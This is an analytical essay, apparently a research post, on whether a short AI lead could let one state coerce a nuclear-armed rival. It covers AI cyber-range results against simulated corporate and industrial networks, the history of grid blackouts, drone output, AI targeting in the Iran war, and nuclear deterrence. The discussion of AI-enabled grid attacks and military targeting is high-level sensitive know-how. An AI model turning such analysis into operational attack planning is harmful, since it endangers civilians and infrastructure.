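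Whether a rival could keep up depends partly on how much computing power it takes to train the best models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) took this as bad news for anyone hoping to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large data centres. Another commenter replied that the very largest models may well have taken more.

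At ordinary efficiency, about 30,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, and China probably has many times that capacity in smuggled chips alone. A Chinese laboratory that stole or guessed the leader's methods could therefore probably repeat a training run of that size. Discovering those methods independently is harder because it takes a great many experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rival that could copy the methods might stay close behind even a rapidly accelerating leader, but if it had to discover everything itself with a tenth of the chips, it would probably fall further behind every month.

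## Whether cyberattacks could shut down a rival's power grid and keep it down

If the gap in capability did widen, the leader could use it soonest in hacking. To win this way, the leader's AI would have to break into networks that professionals defend, cut off the electricity, and keep enough of the country dark for long enough that the government gives in. Tests in 2026 gave strong evidence that AI can break in. The evidence about blackouts comes almost entirely from attacks by human hackers, and it supports the scenario much less.

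### Breaking in

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network and, according to its chief executive, had expected the test to last much longer.

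A model had first beaten an easier test only in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed that test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network, in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. The network in the December test had stronger defences, and according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the testers had not planted any weaknesses in it for the models to find.

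The December test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping hackers. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was looking for intruders or trying to remove them. A configuration error also gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) adds that the network was small, had no real users and was unlike most organisations' networks, and that the models had a single narrow goal.

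The lack of safeguards on the model hardly weakens the evidence, since a state that owned such a model could remove them itself. It matters much more that there were no defenders, because a company that notices an intruder can disconnect the machines involved.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the December test. It came out after April's GPT-5.5, so at most about seven months separate a model that always failed from one that always succeeded. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag by about as much in hacking. This supports the claim that a lead of months can be decisive, at least against a defence that nobody is improving. Progress can also come in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability when it appeared.

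Cost would not limit a state much. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost less than $2 million, although attacking real networks might take far more work.

Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". A state trying to disable a rival's best-protected systems would presumably face some problems that difficult.

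### From a company network to a blackout

An electricity company has office computers for things like billing and email, and control systems that run its power stations and substations. An intruder can take over the office computers and seriously disrupt the company's business without reaching the control systems or causing a blackout. In October 2026, for example, a network intrusion disrupted billing and telephone services at an electric cooperative in Colorado (Topping, 2026, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*).

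AISI also tests models on a simulated industrial control system. The April version of Claude Mythos Preview failed this test, getting stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers. In May AISI reported that a newer version had completed both this test and the easier company network test. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the newer version succeeded on the control system three times in ten.

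This test comes closer to a power grid than any other published AI test, but it involved only one simulated site, whereas a national grid has thousands of sites with equipment of different makes and ages. The United States has nearly 3,000 electricity companies, so an attacker would have to solve many different problems. China has two large state-owned grid companies that serve almost the whole country. Their sites may have more equipment in common, which would help an attacker, but the government can also order every site to take the same precaution on the same day.

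Human hackers have cut off electricity several times. The table lists the main publicly reported attacks on electricity systems, including some that caused no blackout.

| Date | Place | Effect on supply | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Ukraine, three regions | About 225,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours |
| December 2016 | Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's demand | Just over an hour |
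| April 2022 | Ukraine | Defenders said they stopped the attack | None confirmed |
| October 2022 | Ukraine | Outage of unpublished size | Unpublished |
| December 2025 | Poland | No customers lost power | None |
| January 2026 | Caracas | City lost power during a US raid | Brief |
| July 2026 | United Kingdom | One small generator stopped; no noticeable effect on national supply | Generator offline for 4 days |

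The 2015 attack is still the largest for which investigators have published a customer count. A more ambitious attempt in April 2022 could have left about two million people without power, according to a Ukrainian official. The October 2022 outage coincided with a large Russian missile attack, so it is hard to tell how much of it the hackers caused.

In Poland, the national cyber response team found that attackers had hit at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The attackers damaged some equipment and cut the grid operators' contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

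In the most recent case, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, according to a newspaper report summarised in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). The energy minister confirmed only that the incident affected a "small-scale energy generator". A former adviser to British intelligence said that four days might be a quick recovery, depending on how severe the attack was. At about the same time, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 American water utilities, so attackers can already reach many small operators at once.

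Some reported attacks on power grids turn out to have other explanations. In November 2026, several Israeli cities lost power. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) noted that a newspaper had reported a cyberattack without confirming the cause. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that Israel's electricity company blamed a short circuit and said it had started other generators and restored power to everyone.

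### Why the power came back

After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, engineers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Some control centres were still working under restrictions two months later, long after customers had electricity again. An attack can therefore do lasting damage to a grid's computers and still cause only a short blackout.

Even a total grid collapse need not last long if the equipment is intact. In April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in an accident that investigators did not attribute to hackers. Operators had restored almost all of the supply by the next morning, but they had help from neighbouring grids and no attacker was interfering with the recovery.

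*The End of the Gray Zone?*, a paper for a conference at MIT and Harvard, gives a more general explanation of why cyberattacks have achieved so little in war. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) say that the effects of these attacks have usually been temporary and reversible. An attacker needs secret access long before the attack, and a small change to the target's systems can cut off that access. Revealing a weapon also helps the victim defend against it, as Pimpale argued. The paper also cites the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control, so a fast and powerful attack, for example, is harder to control.

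Bahrami and colleagues find that cyberattacks have helped in battle only when the attacker was much stronger than its target. Their examples include Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 and the American raid on Caracas. In each case other forces decided the outcome. The Caracas blackout helped the US special forces who captured President Maduro, though American officials have said little about how they caused it. When the sides were more evenly matched, as in Ukraine in 2022, cyberattacks did limited damage and the defenders recovered quickly.

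Supporters of the short-window scenario could reply that a near-superintelligent AI would make the leader much stronger than its target. That is a fair reading of the cases, but even then the leader would probably still need soldiers or drones ready to exploit the blackout.

### How AI might keep the power off

Bahrami and colleagues think most of these limits come from relying on human hackers. A team of people can study only so many targets and maintain only so much secret access. AI could watch thousands of systems at once, adapt when they change and replace each method defenders discover. The leading state could then reveal one attack and still be able to launch others.

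They propose comparing how fast an attacker does damage with how fast the victim recovers. A grid that an attacker disabled for weeks would be useless to its owner even if every machine in it were intact. A simple sum, which is not from their paper, shows how much this requires:

*regions without power = regions attacked per day × days needed to restore each one.*

Suppose a country has 100 regions. If an attacker cuts power to ten a day and engineers restore each in two days, about 20 regions are without power at any time. To keep all 100 without power, the attacker would have to cut off 50 a day or make each repair take ten days.

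The sum also assumes that the attacker can hit the same region again. If engineers disconnect each region from outside networks when they restore it, and the attacker cannot get back in, the attacker runs out of regions after ten days and the whole country has power by day twelve. A real grid could not recover this neatly, because operators have to match supply to demand continuously and may lack the staff to run everything by hand. But the example shows why the attacker's ability to return matters more than the speed of the first attack.

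Israel's attacks on Iran's petrol stations are the best evidence that an attacker can hit the same target again. Bahrami and colleagues attribute to Israel an attack in October 2021 that disabled about 80 percent of Iran's more than 4,300 stations. In December 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its defences, another attack disabled about 70 percent, and the attackers said they could have disabled all of them. Iran got its stations working again both times, and neither attack made its government change its policy.

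An attacker that destroyed equipment would not need repeated attacks to keep the grid down. Makers of the heaviest grid equipment often take two years or more to deliver an order, and few countries have many spares. Hackers physically damaged equipment with Stuxnet and at an Iranian steel mill in 2022, but nobody has publicly shown such damage across a large part of a grid.

Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that public sources contain no complete example of a strategic AI-enabled cyber campaign. They also leave open whether AI removes Maschmeyer's trade-off or only eases it. One of the two lead authors works for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI hacking agents, so she has a professional interest in what such tools can do.

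### Whether AI helps the attacker more

A system's owner can use the same AI as an attacker to find flaws. In a competition that the US military research agency DARPA ran in 2025, AI systems found 86 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37 percent the year before. They fixed 68 percent of the planted flaws. Bahrami and colleagues also describe a case in which Google's AI found a flaw that criminals were about to exploit, and the flaw was fixed 48 hours later.

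They nevertheless think that AI currently favours the attacker, who needs to find only one way in while the defender must protect everything. Attackers can also use AI without audits or approval, whereas electricity companies must deal with procurement rules and regulators. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a similar argument from David Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who expects automated defences to struggle to keep pace.

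Software makers issued fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, AI has mostly helped attackers to exploit careless organisations faster. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

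Software fixes work only once they are installed, and installation is often the slowest step. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of the known flaws it studied in devices that connect them to the internet during the year, and the median repair took 32 days. Control systems are harder to fix, because an operator may have to test the fix and stop machinery to install it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) warns that operators cannot install fixes on such systems within three days. Siemens Energy, which sells security services to utilities, says in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover.

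A rival could struggle to secure its grid quickly with AI of its own, because repairs take time to install. Even if its AI found every flaw in its power stations in month four of a seven-month lag, engineers might still be installing the repairs in month seven.

Disconnecting equipment is much quicker than repairing it. Ampyx Cyber recommends that operators make less of their equipment reachable from the internet, since this is the only part of the timetable they control. Governments have started to prepare for more drastic isolation. Nozomi Networks' *CI Fortify* describes guidance from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, on how to keep infrastructure running when its owners have to cut it off from other networks. Isolation makes a grid less efficient and harder to monitor, so few companies would choose it in peacetime, but a government that feared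 losing its power supply would probably accept these drawbacks. Isolation would make an intruder already inside the grid much harder to control from abroad, though it would not remove the intruder.

Developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since set up a programme to help infrastructure operators use AI for defence, and the security company Nozomi Networks has joined it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests that defenders use AI to strengthen their systems, detect intruders and automate their response. It also suggests that preparing now could help them keep an advantage.

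In the short-window scenario, however, the leader decides who gets the head start, and it would protect its own grid while trying to leave its rival's exposed. That is difficult when both countries use the same software. Having a flaw repaired everywhere would make the rival safer too, while keeping it secret would leave the leader's own power stations vulnerable to anyone else who found it. The leader could quietly repair only its own systems, but the secret would be more likely to leak with each company it told.

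### What a lead of several months could achieve

A leader with six months could plausibly hack into many of its rival's electricity companies, including some with good security. It could probably cause several blackouts at times of its choosing, each affecting more people than the 2015 attack did. It might already have access to some of the rival's infrastructure, which would save it some conversion time. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had maintained access to some US infrastructure for at least five years, and China accuses the United States of hacking its infrastructure too.

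The same access would let the weaker side hit back. A rival does not need the best AI to use a way in its hackers found years ago, so the leader could not count on keeping its own power on. The leader could first use its AI to search for intruders, but it would have to find nearly all of them.

No publicly confirmed cyberattack has kept a large population without power for a full day. A campaign to force submission might have to last for weeks, while engineers who knew about it disconnected equipment. The record supports Weisiger's doubt that cyberattacks could leave an enemy defenceless, although it mostly reflects what human hackers could do.

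Even a long blackout might not make a government give in. Ukraine kept fighting despite Russian missile and drone attacks on its grid, which did damage that engineers couldn't undo by switching equipment back on. The International Energy Agency found that in 2022 and 2023 Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity and damaged about half of its large substations.

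NATO's air campaign against Serbia in 1999 is a better precedent. In early May, NATO cut off power to about 70 percent of the country. Engineers soon restored much of it, NATO attacked again, and in June Serbia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. But NATO was also bombing many other targets and discussing an invasion, and Russia had stopped backing Serbia's position. Serbia also had no nuclear weapons, could not strike back at the countries bombing it, and gave up control of just one province.

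If the leader demanded that its rival abandon advanced AI, it would be asking for more than a province. The rival would have to weigh several weeks of deadly blackouts against permanent inferiority, and it would know that its own AI was improving in the meantime. The leader could make holding out harder by destroying equipment that takes years to replace, but people would die in a blackout that long, and the rival might respond as it would to bombing.

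## Whether drones and other forces could be fielded in time

Once a hacking tool works, its owner can copy it to thousands of computers in minutes, but each drone needs an airframe, a motor, a battery, usually a warhead, trained people to launch it, and transport to within range of its target. The value of a short lead therefore depends heavily on how much a state can improve its existing weapons with better software.

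### Better software for existing forces

AI has already made choosing targets much faster. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) describes its effect on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests what to strike. According to an American intelligence official, image-recognition AI raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Planning is getting faster too. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI that shortens military decisions from days to minutes.

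Software can also make each drone more effective. Steckler cites an estimate from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The same fleet would then reach roughly four to eight times as many targets. Ukraine's factories took two years to increase their output by a similar factor. One Ukrainian company sells the necessary guidance module for $300, but the module is hardware, and someone still has to make and fit each one.

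A near-superintelligent AI would probably need a data centre, so a small drone could not carry it. The drone would have to run a much smaller model or depend on a radio link that the enemy could jam. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models that fit on such devices perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. The leader's AI might design better small models, but the drone army Amodei describes, with each drone controlled by a powerful AI, would probably need better chips and batteries too.

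Military personnel must also trust new software enough to use it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI update because of doubts about using the system in combat. A government in a hurry could order its captains to install such updates, but it would then discover any faults in battle.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces used Maven to help choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the attack killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Maven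 could reportedly process 5,000 a day, so aircraft, munitions and the number of targets worth hitting probably limited the pace more than finding targets did.

The strikes did not make Iran submit. In June President Trump accepted terms that reopened the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, but included no nuclear deal. In a highly critical article, *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, Turse (2026) called this a return to the prewar situation. But by late November, O'Connor reports, Khamenei's son led the country, Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers, and the strait was effectively closed again. The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory.

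Iran had no nuclear weapons and no comparable AI, and it lost its leader on the first day. If its government could hold out for nine months, a stronger rival might well hold out for six. But Maven only speeds up the choice of targets, and a near-superintelligent AI might also find a better strategy.

Charles Ferguson, a filmmaker and technology writer, instead blames the outcome on an outdated American military in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026). He argues that the United States could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets, and possibly kept the strait open, with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, but that neither it nor Europe can do anything close to this now. His argument supports the claim that AI-controlled drones could be decisive, but it gives a leading state without a large drone fleet little reason to expect a quick victory.

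### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of young children, while a UN mission counted 157 dead.

The cause is still in dispute. Air Force Times reported that, according to CNN's sources, US Central Command had prepared the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed old intelligence, reliance on Maven, and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted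 Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

These accounts could all be partly true. Maven may have recommended the school because its data was out of date, and a person may have approved the strike without noticing. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half, so even a large staff has little time to check each one. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Better AI might catch more outdated data by comparing sources, but a leader with only a few months to win would be under great pressure to skip such checks.

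### How many drones each country makes

Ukraine has roughly doubled its drone production every year since 2023, when it made 800,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* gives a newer, higher target. Figures for other countries are much less reliable.

| Country | Recent output | Plan or forecast |
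|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | At least 4 million in 2025 | 7 million to 10 million in 2026 |
| Russia | Between 1.2 million and about 4 million a year | More than 7 million in 2026 |
| China | About 2 million a year, mostly civilian | 8 million to 15 million in 2026 |
| United States | About 100,000 combat drones a year | 300,000 by 2027 |

All the Russian figures come from Ukraine. Its General Staff said Russia planned to make more than 7 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video headset. Another article in TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence for a much lower range, 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds, and gives the estimate of 2 million for China. The forecast of 8 to 15 million for China comes from Ferguson, who links to a page of statistics about the drone maker DJI,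 so the forecast is weak evidence about weapons.

The United States makes far fewer drones than Ukraine. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, Steckler reports, and at that rate a year's American output would last 11 days. If the United States doubled its production every year, it would need more than five years to match what Ukraine made in 2025.

Production of small drones can grow faster than that when a country starts from almost nothing. The law and policy site Just Security reports that Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, so output doubled roughly every four months. At that pace the United States would still need about 20 months to go from 100,000 drones a year to 4 million, much longer than a six-month lead.

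### From the order to the battlefield

The record of American programmes suggests that 20 months would be optimistic. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by then. Steckler blames slow purchasing rules and weak manufacturing capacity. The quickest recent success was LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone that a small company copied from an Iranian design. It won a contract in summer 2025 and was in combat less than a year later. Even this took longer than the lag that present tests suggest, and it is unknown whether the company can mass-produce the drone.

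A desperate country can test drones very quickly. Ukraine has cut its approval process for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, partly because soldiers can throw away a cheap drone that fails. Training is harder to shorten. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, which is half of a six-month lead. Fully autonomous drones would need fewer pilots, but units would still have to store, move, charge and launch them.

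Steckler expects a major war to remove many of the political and bureaucratic delays, but a war would not supply missing parts. American weapons makers depend on China for batteries, rare earths and other parts, and China makes more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones. One manufacturer told Steckler that limits on Chinese components made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive." The United States could buy from allies. For example, a Ukrainian company working with a British partner won the first round of a Pentagon drone competition, though Ukraine also uses Chinese parts.

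The drone part of the scenario is therefore more plausible if China is the leader. China already has the factories, while the United States would need parts from the country it was trying to defeat. China has other problems, including a shortage of combat data, because it has not fought a war since 1979. A company that led in AI would usually have no weapons or soldiers and would need a government's help to get them.

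### New drones and new defences

Weisiger noted that each advance in drone warfare in Ukraine has led to a countermeasure. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, described how both sides jammed the radio links between drones and their pilots. Russia then began connecting drones to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Ukraine's commanders initially resisted the idea, which looked primitive, and Russia gained an early advantage before Ukraine adopted it. AI guidance has also helped counter jamming, because it lets a drone that has lost its link continue towards a target its pilot has already selected.

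Defenders also learned to use drones against other drones. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies could make up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to Just Security. In February these interceptors brought down 70 percent of the Shahed attack drones stopped in the Kyiv region. Russia had started using Shaheds in the autumn of 2022, so this defence took more than three years to reach that scale.

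The delay in fielding interceptors is encouraging for a leader with a new weapon, because a six-month window would be long enough to do great damage if a rival needed years to build a defence. But Ukraine had other defences in the meantime, and many other changes came faster. Ferguson says that drone makers there now update their products every few weeks, using reports from soldiers at the front. The leader would have no such reports about a weapon that nobody had used, and the rival could start learning from the first attack.

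### RAND's four competitions

Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026) examine these problems more systematically in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They compare quantity with quality, hiding with finding, centralised with decentralised command, and cyber offence with cyber defence. They conclude that the US military should look for ways to use AI that rely on large numbers, deception, local initiative and resistance to hacking.

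On quantity and quality, ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, an account of the RAND study, describes a simple model of combat known as the Lanchester Square Law:

*fighting strength = lethality of each unit × (number of units)².*

In one example, 300 advanced autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, meet 950 cheaper drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheaper drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, so they win. The RAND team thinks a ninefold advantage is probably about the most a state can expect against an advanced opponent. It bases this partly on Germany's first jet fighter, which was about nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven Mustang but was heavily outnumbered.

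Supporters of the short-window scenario could reply that a near-superintelligent AI would design something much more lethal. But because the formula squares the size of each fleet, a side with 100,000 drones would need them to be 400 times as lethal to match a side with 2 million. The model exaggerates the value of numbers when only part of a fleet can reach the fight, and most of China's 2 million drones are civilian. It still shows why a state that is behind in AI but ahead in manufacturing might be very hard to defeat.

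The leading state has to locate its rival's forces before it can destroy them. AI can help by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals much faster than people can. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team expects AI to help the hiding side too, by coordinating decoys and false signals. The team argues that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case, so more computing power may not solve it in time.

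This mathematical argument is weaker than it sounds. An approximate answer is often good enough in war, and the AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has since shown that some hard problems can be solved faster than most experts had assumed. The team argues more convincingly that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. The rival could therefore gain time by hiding its most important forces.

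The RAND team thinks local command would also still have a place in a military that uses AI. Even with a brilliant AI, a headquarters lacks some of what units at the front can see, and those units lack the wider picture. It is therefore still best for senior commanders to set goals and local units to decide how to achieve them. A leading state that ran everything from one data centre would lose some of the benefit of this arrangement, and its forces would be in trouble if the enemy cut their communications.

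The team expects AI to help cyber defenders eventually, because developers can use it to write software with fewer flaws. But utilities install new software slowly, so this offers a rival little protection during a short window.

### Factories run by AI

Supporters can accept these production times and argue that AI would shorten them. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, describes three stages in which automation could transform physical production. First, AI directs human workers and shows them how to work better. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. In the last stage, extremely small machines assemble products from the smallest parts.

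Davidson and Hadshar write that the first stage could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories using present technology could make a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, similarly estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

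These rates would be extraordinary for an economy, but they are slow relative to a six-month lead. Suppose American drone production starts at 100,000 a year and immediately begins doubling every year. In the first six months, the factories would make about 60,000 drones, compared with 50,000 without any growth. Ukraine's army would use up the extra 10,000 in about a day. To reach Ukraine's 2025 level within six months, American output would have to double about every five weeks.

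In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. That might be possible much later, after robots have built many generations of better robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double, and that a robot takes longer to build another robot than an AI takes to improve a program.

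Today's robot industry is also poorly placed to grow very rapidly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Shortages of one precision part limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the present rate.

A government could convert existing factories instead of waiting for robots to build new ones. The United States did this in the Second World War, and *AI 2027* describes a similar conversion of car factories. But the wartime effort also took years. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, completed the first aircraft there in the autumn of 1942, and reached a rate of one an hour in 1944. AI might prevent many of the mistakes that slowed Ford down, and a small drone is far simpler than a bomber. Even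 so, AI would have to speed up the whole process enormously to fit it into a few months.

Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. If so, a leader might spend its short lead building factories while its rival built them faster. The rival could do this with weaker AI if it had more workers, more suppliers and fewer obstacles to construction.

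The leader could avoid most of the delay by building its drones before its AI was ready. The US Army's SkyFoundry programme aims to make or buy millions of drones within two to three years, and the RAND team expects that armies could store autonomous aircraft for years, much as they store missiles. If the stored drones had suitable chips and sensors, the leader might need only weeks to test and install better software, which would satisfy the conversion part of the window condition. But the rival could see the fleet growing for years and build its own drones and interceptors.

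Distance would also be a problem. Most of the small drones in Ukraine fly only tens of kilometres, and an ocean separates the United States from China. The leader would have to place its drones within range before its temporary advantage began, and the rival would have good reason to treat that as preparation for an attack.

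## Whether a nuclear-armed rival could be cornered, or would act first

A country that has lost its electricity and air defences may still be able to destroy its attacker's cities. Nuclear forces have their own generators and communications, and many of the weapons are hard to find. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a first attack to do unacceptable damage in return. The United States keeps its weapons in silos, on submarines and on bombers, while Britain keeps all of its weapons on submarines. Russia and China also move some of their missiles around on trucks.

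The leader in the short-window scenario would therefore have to disarm its rival or bet that the rival would give in without firing.

### Disarming the rival

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that disarming a nuclear-armed rival would remain extremely difficult even with advanced AI. An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying every weapon, stopping the order to fire, or intercepting the missiles. They expect AI to help with all three, but the attacker would need almost complete success against every kind of weapon at nearly the same moment, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

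A small chance of failure per weapon adds up across a large arsenal. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, there is about a one in four chance that at least one survives. This calculation is too simple because it treats the outcome for each weapon as independent. A method used against submarines might work on all of them, or fail on all of them if the rival had secretly learned to fool it.

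The attacker could not find out in advance whether the attack would work, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it.

Defenders can also create doubt cheaply with decoys and camouflage, which don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Some nuclear states have prepared to retaliate even if their government is destroyed. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if the leadership had been destroyed. Missile defence is also difficult. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5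 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

He is least sure about hacking. He thinks it is the most plausible way for AI to interfere with the command of nuclear forces, but outsiders can hardly judge the danger because the command networks are secret. States also protect these networks better than almost any others and keep several independent ones.

The political scientist James Fearon also argues, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025), that if one state tried to escape mutual vulnerability, its rival would work hard to restore it and would have many ways to do so even without AGI. A state that can destroy even some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. Fearon therefore doubts that reaching AGI first would bring the sudden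 military leap that could justify panic or a preventive attack.

His argument is about AGI, and it is weaker when applied to something much more capable. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They write that guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to call disarmament impossible, but it is much less help to a president who has to decide whether to attack.

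### How deterrence could weaken

Disarming a rival is physically difficult partly because of the cost. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could make countering a nuclear force cheaper than maintaining one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country defending against missiles runs out of money first. If AI-run engineering cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the rival would run out first.

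That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold. Elsewhere Pimpale suggests that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, which would only make the two prices equal. He also assumes that the rival's costs don't fall, which is hard to believe if the rival's AI is only months behind. He expects the danger to come in the mid-2030s, from several enormous construction programmes. His argument is serious for a lead of many years, but it gives little support to the idea that a state could disarm a rival within months.

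Faster science might matter sooner. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed for the first time, but the science would already be fifty years ahead of what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's life. The scenario is illustrative, since Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting dates.

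The example covers a decade, and a discovery has to become working equipment before it endangers a submarine. But the example shows how slowly a defender could replace anything that became vulnerable. No navy could design and build a new class of submarine during a six-month lag, so the defender would have to depend on the cheaper measures that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe.

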